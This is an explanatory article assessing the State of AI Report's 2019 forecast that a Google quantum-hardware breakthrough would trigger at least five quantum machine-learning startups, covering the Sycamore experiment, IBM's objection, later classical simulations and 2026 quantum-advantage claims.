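# The State of AI Report's 2019 forecast of a Google quantum breakthrough and new quantum machine-learning startups

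## What did the 2019 report predict, and how was it graded?

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck that reviews the year's research, business and politics in artificial intelligence. The investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth published the first edition in 2018. They ended their editions with forecasts for the next 12 months and publicly graded them a year later. In one of the six forecasts they published on 28 June 2019, they predicted that Google would have a major breakthrough in quantum hardware, and that this would lead people to found at least five quantum machine-learning startups. That October, Google announced that its Sycamore processor had done a calculation that no ordinary computer could practically do, a claim that IBM disputed. On 1 October 2020, Benaich and Hogarth graded their forecast "Sort of".

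### The report and its authors

Benaich founded Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and has a PhD in cancer research. Hogarth co-founded the concert service Songkick and by 2020 had personally invested in more than 60 startups. They wrote the report together until 2022, and Benaich says in *Full Reference for LLMs* that he has been its only author since 2023. The ninth edition came out in October 2026, and the report still grades its past forecasts. Introducing that edition, Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, highlights three forecasts that proved correct, including one that the chipmaker NVIDIA would fail to buy the chip designer Arm, but the quantum forecast is not among them.

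By the time Hogarth and Benaich graded the forecast, Hogarth was chairing Phasecraft, a company that academics from University College London and the University of Bristol set up to write software for quantum computers. The 2020 deck disclosed this in his biography. Phasecraft announced its first £750,000 of investment on 3 June 2019, less than four weeks before the forecast appeared. University of Bristol's *Quantum computing company* (2019) does not name Hogarth among the investors. In *Phasecraft*, Hogarth recalls meeting the company in 2019 and joining its board as chair, but he gives no month, so he may have met the founders before or after he and Benaich wrote the forecast. Phasecraft focuses on materials science and optimisation, and the two forecasters did not count it towards the five startups, so the connection did not directly help the grade.

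### The terms in the forecast

A classical computer, meaning any ordinary computer or supercomputer, works on bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer works on qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them, when each gives one or the other. Fully describing a set of qubits takes a list of numbers, called the state vector, that doubles in length with each added qubit. Ten qubits need 1,024 numbers, and fifty need about a quadrillion. This growth is a large part of why physicists expect quantum computers to do some things that classical ones cannot.

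Quantum supremacy is the point at which a quantum computer does a task that no classical computer can do in a practical amount of time. Many people now call it "quantum advantage". The task need not be useful. In his writing on Phasecraft, Hogarth sets a stricter standard, "scientific quantum advantage", which requires a machine to do something scientifically useful that was previously impossible on a classical computer.

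Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data, and in quantum machine learning a quantum computer does part of that work. *The next big thing Quantum machine learning*, an explainer from the consultancy Roland Berger, quotes Google as saying that many AI tasks come down to solving hard optimization problems or sampling efficiently, which it hoped to do with quantum computers. So it was at least reasonable to think that if Google's hardware improved sharply, some founders would try machine learning first.

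### The forecast and its conditions

The 2019 report predicted that Google would make a "major breakthrough" in the hardware of quantum computers, "triggering the formation" of five or more "new startups" that would be "trying to do" quantum machine learning. The original wording appears on State of AI Report's online scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

The one-sentence prediction set seven conditions. The advance had to come from Google and be a major hardware breakthrough. It had to cause the founding of companies, which had to number at least five, be new, and be attempting quantum machine learning. All of this had to happen within 12 months, the report's forecast horizon.

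"Major breakthrough" leaves more room for dispute than "Google" or "5". Real qubits make errors and lose their quantum properties easily, so a maker can improve the hardware by adding qubits, cutting the error rate or keeping the qubits stable for longer. Benaich and Hogarth did not say which of these would count, how large the improvement had to be, or who would decide. Their forecast also did not mention quantum supremacy, which appeared only in the grade.

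"Triggering" is the hardest condition to check. A founder might say in an interview that Google's result was the reason for starting a company. Otherwise, one could look for a jump in the number of new companies after the announcement, compared with the years before it. The State of AI Report specified neither test. "New" could mean founded after the forecast or after the breakthrough, but only the second reading fits "triggering", since Google's result can't have prompted the founding of a company that already existed. "Trying to do" quantum machine learning could describe a firm that does nothing else or a larger business with two people working on it.

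The startups also had a tighter deadline than Google, which had the full year, because their founders were expected to respond to the breakthrough. With a result in October 2019, they had about eight months, until the end of June 2020, to hear the news, decide to act on it, set up a company and become visible enough for two investors in London to count them.

State of AI Report (2026), the publication's account of its own accuracy, describes each forecast as having a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The quantum forecast more or less fits this description, but it gives no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether Benaich and Hogarth thought it very likely or unlikely but interesting enough to print.

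A forecast that needs two things to happen is less likely to come true than either of them alone. The chance that both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Suppose, using numbers invented here for illustration, that Google had a 0.7 chance of a major breakthrough in the year, and that a breakthrough had a 0.3 chance of triggering five suitable startups. The whole forecast then had a chance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or about one in five. Someone could be fairly confident about Google and still expect the forecast to fail.

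The deck gives no reason for the second half of the forecast. The text of its 136 slides mentions quantum computing only in this forecast, and no slide covers Google's hardware programme or the quantum startups that already existed. Benaich discussed the 2019 edition with the technology site ZDNet, but the part of the interview about the predictions, which survives as WordLift's *AI applications, chips, deep tech, and geopolitics in 2019* (2019), doesn't mention quantum computing either.

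### The grade

Hogarth and Benaich (2020) graded the forecast "Sort of" 15 months later, in a table on the ninth slide of the next *State of AI Report*. As evidence, they wrote that Google had demonstrated quantum supremacy in October 2019, and that many new quantum startups had launched that year but only four companies were "explicitly working on quantum ML": Cambridge Quantum, Rahko, Xanadu and QC Ware.

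The evidence for the Google breakthrough is direct, if one accepts the company's claim and agrees that supremacy is a major breakthrough in hardware. The evidence for new startups is weak. The slide gave no founding dates, so readers could not tell from it whether any of the four was new. It also treated 2019 as the relevant year, although nearly half of the year had passed when the forecast came out and most of it had passed when Google made its announcement. There was also no evidence on whether Google's result had led anyone to start a company.

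One reason may be that the slide no longer contained the causal claim. Its "Our 2019 Prediction" column replaced "triggering the formation of" with "and", so that Google has its breakthrough "and 5 new startups focused on quantum ML are formed". This version is easier to satisfy because the breakthrough doesn't have to cause the startups. To return to the invented numbers, suppose that after a breakthrough there was a 0.3 chance of it triggering five such startups, but a 0.5 chance of five appearing for any reason. The reworded prediction would then have a 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 chance of coming true, up from 0.21.

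The 2020 slide shortened all six forecasts to fit its table, so it would be unfair to read the change to this one as a dodge. The short version is also stricter in one respect, because a company can be "trying to do" quantum machine learning without being "focused on" it. But the slide dropped the word that expressed the most interesting part of the claim. According to the page that now introduces *State of AI Report 2019* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2019), a fair review has to preserve the numbers, organizations and behaviors in the original wording. The 2020 slide kept the number five and the reference to Google but omitted the behavior.

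Today's scorecard restores the prediction's original wording, including "triggering". The label has changed from "Sort of" to "Partial", and the explanation is now one line: Google achieved supremacy "but only ~4 startups" were explicitly on quantum machine learning. The four companies are no longer named, and their number is now approximate rather than exact. The explanation still doesn't address whether Google's breakthrough triggered the startups.

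### The other forecasts of 2019 and the rule for partials

The quantum forecast was the only one of the six to get a middling grade. Hogarth and Benaich marked four of the others as right and one as wrong.

| Forecast of June 2019 | Grade in 2020 | Evidence on the slide |
|---|---|---|
| New startups applying recent language-AI research together raise over $100 million | Yes | Eleven named companies, whose listed funding adds up to $720 million |
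| No self-driving car company drives more than 15 million miles in 2019 | Yes | Waymo, the highest of three companies listed, drove 1.45 million |
| A large company outside the five US technology giants adopts privacy-preserving machine learning | Yes | A drug-discovery consortium that includes GlaxoSmithKline, Merck and Novartis |
| Universities set up undergraduate degrees in AI | Yes | Programmes in the US, Singapore and Abu Dhabi |
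| A Google quantum breakthrough triggers at least five quantum machine-learning startups | Sort of | Quantum supremacy, and four companies |
| A major AI company substantially changes its governance model | No | "Nope, business as usual" |

Some of these were not close calls. Waymo drove about a tenth of the mileage that would have made the self-driving forecast wrong. The full "Yes" for the privacy forecast is more of a stretch. That forecast, too, lost a condition in the 2020 table. It originally said the company would adopt these techniques to strengthen its data security and its policy on user privacy, but the consortium on the slide was pooling machine-learning work to find drugs. The grades seem to follow the spirit of a forecast more than its letter, and the "Sort of" for the quantum forecast fits that pattern.

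The 2020 slide did not define "Sort of". The State of AI Report's current rules define a partial as a forecast that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. This can happen when the event is bigger or smaller than forecast, when the trend is real but someone else drives it, or when the numbers fall just short of a threshold. Four startups when the forecast needed five looks like a clear case of the last, provided all four were the kind the forecast described.

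The quantum forecast's partial grade counts toward only one of the two accuracy figures that the State of AI Report publishes. The strict figure counts only full hits, so 2019 scores 4 out of 6, or 67%. The other figure counts each partial as half a hit, which raises 2019 to 4.5 out of 6, or 75%, the best result of the eight years graded so far. That year also had the fewest forecasts, and the half-credit for the quantum forecast adds eight percentage points to its score. The 69 forecasts graded since 2018 include 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, for an overall accuracy of 48% on the strict figure and 57% with half-credit.

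Benaich and Hogarth graded the 2019 predictions themselves. Because of this weakness, under the published rules, readers should treat partials "with appropriate suspicion". Two partials from other years show why, since they don't fit the definition well. The 2018 prediction that deep learning, the dominant method in AI, would continue to dominate the discussion got a partial because it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate", although no specific condition had failed. A 2023 prediction that the authorities would investigate a generative-AI media company over misuse in the 2024 US election got one with the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time", although the event had not happened at all.

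## What did Google's quantum computer do in October 2019?

The grade for the Google half of the forecast depends on one experiment. On 23 October 2019, Google announced that its Sycamore chip had taken 200 seconds to run a sequence of randomly chosen operations on 53 qubits a million times, reading out the result each time. Google estimated that a state-of-the-art supercomputer would need about 10,000 years to do the same. The output was a long list of nearly random numbers with no practical use. Google chose the task because it is hard for classical computers.

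### The chip

Google's paper first became public as a NASA copy, Rieffel (2019), *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*, which the agency filed under the name of one of its own scientists, who was one of many authors. Google's Sycamore processor is a rectangular grid of 54 qubits, each a small superconducting circuit that Google cools to below 20 millikelvin, a fiftieth of a degree above absolute zero. One qubit did not work, which left 53.

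Operations on qubits are called gates, and on Sycamore they are short control pulses. A single-qubit gate changes the state of one qubit with a 25-nanosecond microwave pulse. A two-qubit gate lets two neighbouring qubits interact for 12 nanoseconds, which usually leaves them entangled, meaning that a full description of either qubit must include the other.

Google's 72-qubit Bristlecone chip of 2018 had more qubits than Sycamore, but Sycamore's gates still worked well when many of them ran at once. An adjustable coupler between each pair of neighbouring qubits can switch their interaction off. In the blog post that announced the result, *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*, Martinis and Boixo (2019) credit this control with greatly reducing errors. Two-qubit gates failed 0.36% of the time when the team tested pairs in isolation, and 0.62% of the time with the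 whole chip running. Sycamore therefore provided the real hardware advance that the forecast required, by lowering error rates rather than adding qubits.

### Random circuit sampling

A quantum circuit is a list of gates to apply in order. In random circuit sampling, the experimenters choose the gates at random, run the same circuit many times, and record the string of zeros and ones from each run.

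Google built its circuits in cycles. In each cycle, every qubit received one of three single-qubit gates, picked at random, and then two-qubit gates acted on pairs of neighbouring qubits. The pairs changed from cycle to cycle so that each qubit interacted with all its neighbours. The largest circuits had 20 cycles, with 1,113 single-qubit gates and 430 two-qubit gates. At the end, the team measured all 53 qubits.

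Repeated runs give different strings because measurement is random, but some strings are much more likely than others. Each possible string has an amplitude, a number whose squared size is the string's probability. Many paths through the circuit contribute to that amplitude, and their contributions mostly reinforce one another for some strings and mostly cancel for others. The same effect, called interference, produces the bright and dark speckles in scattered laser light. In a random circuit with enough gates, about 63% of the strings have a probability below the average of 1 in 2⁵³, while nearly 2% have more than four times the average. To do the task properly, a computer has to produce each string in proportion to its probability.

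The most direct way to simulate the circuit on a classical computer is to store the whole state vector and update it gate by gate. For 53 qubits, the vector contains about 9 quadrillion numbers, and the work doubles with each additional qubit. Google's collaborators simulated up to 43 qubits this way on a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany. Google AI Quantum and collaborators (2020) estimated in *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* that no existing supercomputer had enough working memory for more than about 49 qubits.

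Another method avoids the memory problem by cutting the chip into two halves, each small enough to simulate easily. But some two-qubit gates cross the cut, and each can link the halves in up to four ways. The program has to add up the results for every combination. The 20-cycle circuits had 35 crossing gates, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁹ combinations. Extra cycles add more of them, so the running time grows exponentially with the length of the circuit.

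### How Google measured the fidelity

Real gates make errors, so Google had to show that Sycamore's output was more than noise. It used this estimate of fidelity:

F = 2ⁿ⟨P(x)⟩ − 1

Here n is the number of qubits, and x is a string that the quantum computer produced. P(x), which has to be calculated on a classical computer, is the probability that an error-free quantum computer would produce x. The angle brackets mean the average over all the strings collected.

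If the output is pure noise, every string is equally likely, the average of P(x) is 1/2ⁿ, and F is 0. An error-free machine produces strings with a higher P(x) more often, which raises the average to 2/2ⁿ, and F is 1. Between these extremes, F is roughly the share of runs without errors, because a single error usually scrambles the speckle pattern and a run with an error contributes almost nothing to F.

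The formula needs P(x), which nobody can calculate for the circuits of most interest. Rieffel and colleagues estimated that checking the hardest ones directly would take millions of years, so they used two kinds of simplified circuit instead. In a "patch" circuit, they removed all the two-qubit gates along a line across the chip, leaving two separate halves, then calculated the fidelity of each half and multiplied the two. In an "elided" circuit, they removed only some of those gates, from the early cycles, so the halves still became entangled. Elided circuits take longer to simulate than patch circuits but are more like the full circuits.

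To test whether the simplified circuits were a fair substitute, Google AI Quantum and collaborators also ran complete circuits with the two-qubit gates in an order that is easier to simulate. They could calculate the fidelity, F, of these circuits without removing any gates, for up to 53 qubits and 14 cycles. Patch circuits typically came within 5% of the complete circuits' fidelity. Elided circuits averaged 1.01 times the complete circuits' fidelity, with a standard deviation of 5%.

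The elided versions of the 20-cycle circuits had a fidelity of (2.24 ± 0.21) × 10⁻³, or about 0.22%, based on 30 million samples spread over ten circuits. Roughly one run in 450 was free of errors. The team had to infer the fidelity of the full 20-cycle circuits from this result because it never calculated that fidelity directly.

There is a separate check, which anyone can reproduce with a calculator. If errors strike independently, the fidelity should equal the chance that every gate and every measurement works. With the whole chip running, the average error was 0.16% for a single-qubit gate, 0.62% for a two-qubit gate and 3.8% for reading out a qubit. This gives:

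(1 − 0.0016)¹¹¹³ × (1 − 0.0062)⁴³⁰ × (1 − 0.038)⁵³ ≈ 0.168 × 0.069 × 0.128 ≈ 0.0015

That is 0.15%. The team predicted 0.2%, using each component's separately measured error instead of the averages. I put a good deal of weight on this agreement.

The measured fidelity did not fall well below the prediction, which is evidence against an extra source of error that affects large entangled systems but not small ones.

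The signal was so small that detecting it clearly required many samples. The statistical uncertainty in F is about 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. A million samples give an uncertainty of 0.001, so a fidelity of 0.00224 would be only 2.2 standard deviations above zero, which is barely a detection. With 30 million samples, the uncertainty falls to about 0.00018, and the same fidelity is 12 standard deviations above zero. The reported uncertainty, 0.00021, is slightly larger because it also allows for drift in the chip's performance.

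### Where the 10,000 years came from

Nobody ran the classical computation to the end, so the famous comparison is between a measured quantum time and an extrapolated classical one. Sycamore took 200 seconds per million samples, most of it spent communicating with the control electronics. For three million samples, the quantum processor itself ran for about 30 of the 600 seconds.

Google estimated the classical running time using the method that cuts the chip in two. It divided the job into 4³⁰ pieces, about a quintillion, and timed the first 1,000 on its cloud servers, where they took an average of 246 seconds each. Google allowed for the fact that a classical computer only has to match Sycamore's low fidelity, and so needs to do only about 0.2% of the work. The total came to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ core-hours, or about 18,000 years on a million processor cores, so the published figure of 10,000 years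 is best read as an order of magnitude.

The estimate also depended on the algorithm. Google AI Quantum and collaborators described, but had not implemented, a shortcut that could cut the time by a factor of 16, from 10,000 years to about 600. Rieffel and colleagues expected others to eventually find simulations that needed less computation, but thought that better quantum hardware would keep outpacing them. Hackett (2019), in *IBM Disputes Google's Leaked 'Quantum Supremacy' Claim*, reported on 21 October, two days before the official announcement, that IBM's scientists had rejected the claim.

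### What the result meant for machine learning

The experiment did not involve learning from data, and random circuit sampling has no known use in machine learning. The result could still count as quantum supremacy, as the physicist who proposed the term in 2012 explained in *Why I Called It 'Quantum Supremacy'* (Preskill, 2019). But the lack of a machine-learning use matters here because the forecast expected the breakthrough to lead people to found machine-learning companies. In *Rumors hint that Google has accomplished quantum supremacy*, Science News quoted the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London, who considered the machine "*very* far" from one that could compute anything useful.

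Google's announcement gave would-be founders some encouragement, but it offered neither a machine-learning algorithm that beat classical ones nor immediate access to the chip. Rieffel and colleagues listed machine learning among the possible early uses, along with optimization, materials science and chemistry, and wrote that they were "only one creative algorithm away from valuable near-term applications". Martinis and Boixo reported that the team was already working on generative machine learning. They also planned to open such processors to outside companies "in the future".

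### How foreseeable was it in June 2019?

Google had been saying for years that it intended to demonstrate quantum supremacy. In *A blueprint for demonstrating quantum supremacy with superconducting qubits* (2017), Neill, Roushan and colleagues tested a nine-qubit chip and found an error of around 0.4% per qubit per cycle. They concluded that if similar error rates held for about 50 qubits, they could explore quantum behaviour that was otherwise inaccessible.

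Google kept to its plan more closely than to its timetable. In *Quantum Supremacy*, a 2017 conference abstract, Martinis planned a 49-qubit demonstration for that year, but it did not happen. In March 2018, Kelly was "cautiously optimistic" in *A Preview of Bristlecone, Google's New Quantum Processor* that the 72-qubit Bristlecone chip would succeed. Two months later, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba argued that classical simulations could match Bristlecone. Google eventually used a different chip for the demonstration.

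Outsiders had some reason to be sceptical. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 92 people answered the question *Will quantum computing "supremacy" be achieved by 2025?*, which closed in mid-2018. Together they gave it a 35% chance.

By June 2019 the public evidence was much stronger. MIT Technology Review's *Google has enlisted NASA to help it prove quantum supremacy within months* (2018) had reported that NASA had agreed to compare Google's hardware with classical simulations around July 2019. Ten days before Benaich and Hogarth published their forecast, Quanta Magazine's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing's Rise?* (2019) described how quickly Google's checks were getting harder. A laptop could reproduce the quantum chip's calculation in December 2018, but by February the team needed a million processors. Hartmut Neven, who ran Google's quantum lab, told the magazine that "the writing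 is on the wall" and that the team often said it expected to achieve supremacy in 2019.

Benaich and Hogarth deserve credit for reading the signs correctly, but a well-informed reader could have given the Google half of their forecast a high probability, even after allowing for the missed dates.

The experiment had probably already succeeded by the time of the forecast on 28 June. Martinis and Boixo wrote in October that the team had achieved its supremacy results "last spring", but nothing suggests that the two investors knew about them. *Nature* received the paper, Arute and Brandão (2019), *Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor*, on 22 July, 24 days after the forecast, according to its publication record. On a strict reading, Google's breakthrough came too early for the forecast to count as a prediction, and only the announcement fell within the 12 months. Counting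 the announcement seems fairer, since a result that Google had kept to itself could hardly have inspired outsiders to start companies.

The news leaked early. One copy of the Rieffel file carries a NASA server stamp of 13 September 2019, and the *Financial Times* reported on the paper a week later, after NASA had taken it down. *Google Claims 'Quantum Supremacy,' Marking a Major Milestone in Computing* (Hackett, 2019) cites a source at Google who suggested that NASA had published the paper by accident before peer review was complete. *Nature* accepted the paper on 20 September, the day the story broke. The leak gave anyone whom the result might have prompted to start a company about an extra month, for a total of a little over nine months before the forecast expired.

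## Did IBM's objection undo Google's claim?

IBM's objection undid Google's estimate of 10,000 years, but not the experiment. On 21 October 2019, IBM researchers estimated that the Summit supercomputer could complete Sycamore's task in 2.5 days, but they did not run the calculation. Other researchers completed the task on classical computers in 2021, and by 2024 a classical computer had done it faster than Sycamore. IBM never disputed that Google had built better hardware, which is all the first half of the forecast required.

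### IBM's argument

Google had based its estimate on the slow method that cuts the chip in two, because no supercomputer had enough working memory to hold the state vector of 53 qubits. *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits* (Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping the state vector on Summit's hard disks instead. Summit, an IBM-designed machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was then the world's most powerful supercomputer.

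The plan depends on a simple sum. Each number in the state vector takes up 8 bytes, so 53 qubits need:

2⁵³ × 8 bytes ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶ bytes = 72 petabytes

IBM's method needed 72 petabytes of disk to simulate Google's 53 qubits, and Summit had 250. (IBM gives the requirement as 64 petabytes because it counts in binary units, which are slightly larger.) Each additional qubit doubles the requirement. A 54-qubit simulation would still fit at 144 petabytes, but 55 qubits would need 288, so Google would have needed two more qubits to rule out the method on Summit.

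Disks are slow, so the plan minimizes reads and writes. The program loads a slice of the state vector into memory, applies every gate it can within that slice, writes the slice back and loads the next. It then slices the vector along different qubits to apply the remaining gates. Moving the whole vector between memory and disk five times takes 1.9 of the estimated 2.55 days, while the arithmetic takes only about four hours.

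IBM's method also scales well to longer circuits. Pednault and colleagues estimated that simulating 36 cycles would take 6.45 days, whereas the computation required by Google's method grows exponentially with the number of cycles. IBM's method would also produce every amplitude almost exactly, while Sycamore's fidelity was about 0.2%. Once the full list of amplitudes was on disk, one could draw any number of samples from it.

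Pednault and colleagues wrote that they "did not carry out these calculations". For their analysis, they combined scaled-up published timings from another supercomputer with IBM's internal tests of Summit's disks and network.

IBM's second argument was about the definition of quantum supremacy. *On "quantum supremacy"* took the term's original meaning to be the point where quantum computers can do things that classical ones can't. If Summit could do the task in days, "this threshold has not been met". IBM's researchers also disliked the term, which they thought almost everyone outside the field would misunderstand. Hackett quotes a version of the post that recommended people stop using the term.

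No machine could ever satisfy the strict definition. As Nautilus' *Google and IBM Clash Over Milestone Quantum Computing Experiment* (2019) pointed out, a classical computer can do any calculation that a quantum computer can, given enough time. So the definition needs the words "in practice", and 2.5 days on the whole of the world's best supercomputer is a borderline case. It is about 1,000 times as long as the 200 seconds Sycamore took.

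### The replies

Google stood by its claim. A spokesperson quoted in Vice's *Why IBM Thinks Google Hasn't Achieved 'Quantum Supremacy'* welcomed better simulations but said it was crucial to test them on real supercomputers. In slides for a 2020 conference, Martinis objected to IBM's "non-standard use of disk memory" and promised a Sycamore chip with at least 57 qubits. He called the argument a distraction from the real issue, the performance of quantum hardware.

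The complaint about disks is weak, because Summit had them and a claim about what classical computers can't do has to account for all their parts. The complaint that nobody had run the program is stronger, because Martinis was right that efficient supercomputer code is tricky to write and that runs fail. But Google's 10,000-year estimate was also an extrapolation.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, made a stronger case for Google in his blog post *Quantum supremacy: the gloves are off* (2019). He had reviewed Google's paper for *Nature* and co-invented the algorithm behind the 10,000-year estimate, so he was not neutral. He still thought IBM's analysis was "basically right", but considered the growth in difficulty as qubits are added more important. By his count, storing the state vector of 60 qubits would take 33 Summits, and 70 qubits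 would take enough of them to fill a city. Neither side denied that the exponential size of the quantum state made the task hard. William Fefferman of the University of Chicago similarly told *Nautilus* that IBM had disproved the 10,000-year estimate but none of Google's core claims.

Growth rates alone can't settle the matter, though. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, notes that if only scaling counted, a five-qubit experiment would already show quantum advantage. The machine also has to beat the classical computers of its day. Aaronson accepted that this part of the claim could stop being true, and compared quantum supremacy to eradicating measles, which people could achieve, lose and achieve again.

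### The classical simulations that people ran

The methods that eventually beat Sycamore used tensor networks instead of disks. A tensor network represents a circuit as a web of small tables of numbers, one for each gate. Multiplying the tables and summing over the connections between them gives the amplitudes. The sums can be done in any order with the same result, but some orders take far less computation, and researchers kept finding better ones.

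At first they produced only estimates. *Quantum Advantage* (Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026) describes an early estimate of 195 days on Summit. In May 2020, according to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024), another team simulated the easier 14-cycle circuits in 264 seconds and estimated that the full 20 cycles would take 12 hours. Kshetrimayum and colleagues consider that extrapolation unrealistic. When the forecast's 12 months ended in June 2020, nobody had completed the full task on a classical computer.

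The first large simulation runs came in 2021. *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits* (2021) reported a million strings with a very high score on Google's test, but many of their bits were fixed in advance, so the strings were correlated, while Sycamore's samples were independent. That November, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021; journal version 2022) reported uncorrelated samples in *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*. Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) then beat Sycamore's time in *Leapfrogging Sycamore*. All three teams used graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that also train most AI systems.

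| Run | Hardware | Output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore, 2019 | 53 qubits | 1 million independent samples | 200 seconds |
| *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits* | 60 GPUs | 1 million correlated samples | 5 days |
| Pan and colleagues | 512 GPUs | About 1 million independent samples | About 15 hours |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,432 GPUs | 3 million independent samples | 86.4 seconds (Sycamore: 600) |

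Pan and colleagues only had to match Sycamore's low fidelity, so they deleted eight connections from the network. Each deletion halves the fidelity and makes the calculation much easier. Eight deletions reduced the fidelity to 1/256, or 0.39%, and smaller approximations lowered it to 0.37%, still higher than Sycamore's. Their run took 270 times as long as Google's. They estimated that a next-generation supercomputer could do it in a few dozen seconds, but that was a projection, like IBM's.

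In 2024, Zhao and colleagues matched Sycamore's score of 0.2% on the formula Google used to estimate fidelity, but the fidelity of the state they simulated was about 0.018%. They exploited a weakness in the formula, which gives likelier strings higher scores. Their program calculated approximate probabilities for 1,024 times as many strings as it needed and kept the likeliest. This raises the score without making the simulation more accurate.

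Whether Zhao and colleagues did the same task as Sycamore depends on how the task is defined. If it is to reach a score, they did it seven times faster. If it is to sample from a state of a given fidelity, which Hangleiter thinks is the best reading of these experiments, their fidelity was too low by a factor of 11. The computation needed rises roughly in proportion to fidelity, so matching Sycamore's fidelity on the same GPUs would have taken about 16 minutes, against Sycamore's 10. But their running time fell in proportion to the number of GPUs, so about 2,300 should have been enough to match Sycamore's time. On either definition, Sycamore had lost its lead in speed by 2024, though it still used less energy, at 4.3 kilowatt-hours to the GPUs' 13.7.

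### The statistical criticism

IBM accepted Google's data, but the mathematician Gil Kalai, who had long predicted that quantum supremacy was impossible, did not. According to Aaronson, Kalai first objected that Google had never measured the full range of output probabilities on a smaller chip and that it had to recalibrate the qubits for each circuit. Aaronson answered that Google had published that measurement in 2018, and that Martinis had told him the recalibration claim was false.

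Kalai then spent several years studying Google's published data with Yosef Rinott and Tomer Shoham. They found that the output of some small circuits did not fit Google's simple model of noise. They also questioned how the components' error rates could predict the fidelity of a whole circuit so closely. The close match supports Google's claim only if Google's team measured the error rates separately and did not adjust them afterwards, and outsiders have had to take much of that on trust.

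A later paper tested Google's claim more directly. Google published its samples in 2019, when nobody could calculate the probabilities needed to score the hardest ones, so the team couldn't have tuned them to pass. The lack of such a check had been Aaronson's biggest complaint as a reviewer. *Verifying quantum supremacy experiments with multiple amplitude tensor network contraction* (2022) reported that a Chinese Sunway supercomputer calculated the probabilities of three million of the samples in 8.5 days. They scored 0.191%, against Google's estimate of 0.224%.

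With three million samples, the statistical uncertainty is about 0.058 percentage points. The score is therefore 3.3 standard deviations above zero, the score expected from pure noise, and well within one standard deviation of Google's estimate. This makes it very unlikely that Sycamore's signal was only noise, although some questions about the noise model remain.

A subtler worry is that the score is a good guide to fidelity only when the chip's error rate is below a certain threshold. Above it, the score can stay high while the fidelity collapses. Hangleiter places the 2019 experiment right at the threshold and Google's later one well below it.

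### Larger experiments

Google and its rivals repeated the experiment with more qubits and fewer errors. A team at the University of Science and Technology of China used 56 qubits in 2021 and later 60. The Sunway researchers cite estimates that the 56-qubit circuit was 26 times harder to simulate than Sycamore's and the 60-qubit circuit 40,000 times harder. Google used 70 qubits in a paper published in 2024, exceeding what Martinis had promised, and the Chinese team used 83 in 2025. IBM's disk method would need about 38,000 Summit supercomputers to simulate 70 qubits.

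The American-British company Quantinuum used charged atoms held in traps instead of superconducting circuits. It ran 56 qubits and then 98, with a fidelity of around 10%, compared with roughly 0.1% for the superconducting chips.

As of September 2026, Hangleiter knew of only one experiment in this series that anyone had simulated, the one from 2019, though he thought the 56-qubit Chinese experiment could be simulated too. He concludes that physicists have achieved quantum advantage, but with loopholes, because nobody can directly check the hardest outputs. When he informally asked colleagues, fewer than half seemed to agree. Many had dismissed the idea after classical computers caught up with Sycamore and had not followed the later experiments.

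Google has since turned to a different kind of task. In 2025 it used Willow, a 105-qubit chip with about a quarter of Sycamore's two-qubit error rate, to measure how a small disturbance spreads through a quantum system and partly returns when the operations run backwards. Google calls these measurements "quantum echoes". Unlike random samples, they give a number that another quantum computer could confirm. Kshetrimayum and colleagues report that the 65-qubit version took 2.1 hours per circuit, against an estimated 3.2 years on the Frontier supercomputer. This comparison has the same weakness as the 2019 claim, because the classical time is an estimate based on the best methods the claimants tried.

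### IBM's own claims in 2026

By 2026 IBM itself was claiming that quantum advantage had arrived. "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era," said Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, who had co-written the company's 2019 blog post. StorageReview's *IBM Quantum Advantage* quoted his statement.

On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced an experiment designed to address the checking problem in Google's. The researchers began with a circuit made only of Clifford gates, a restricted set that classical computers can simulate easily, so they could measure its fidelity directly. They then added 468 T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate. They placed the T gates only where these would not disturb the error checks, so they could still guarantee a minimum fidelity. The run used 70 encoded qubits and took about 16 minutes.

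Within weeks, in August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) challenged the claim in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. They calculated the exact probabilities of all 2,051 published output strings in 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs. IBM's qubits sat in a line with two open ends, so the researchers could work along it from one end, which kept the calculation small. They estimated that producing equivalent samples would take under 11 minutes.

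IBM and its partners closed the line into a ring. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) describes this version, which had 64 qubits, 314 T gates and a guaranteed fidelity of at least 0.349. Manabe and colleagues judged it beyond their method. In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues matched it on eight GPUs in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026), taking 864 seconds to IBM's 870 and reaching a fidelity of at least 0.908. This was possible partly because the error checks needed for IBM's guarantee left few places for T gates early in the circuit, and late T gates add little to the work of simulating it classically.

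Other claims on IBM hardware are still open. According to StorageReview, the software company Algorithmiq published a 56-qubit simulation of a quantum material and said that no classical method had reliably reproduced the results across the full problem in eight months. In September, *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) reported running Google's original task on IBM's Nighthawk chip, with 61 qubits, 36 cycles and a million samples in 19 seconds. The researchers estimated how much classical computation the task would need assuming unlimited memory, so IBM's 2019 objection would not apply to their estimate.

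### Supremacy and the hardware breakthrough

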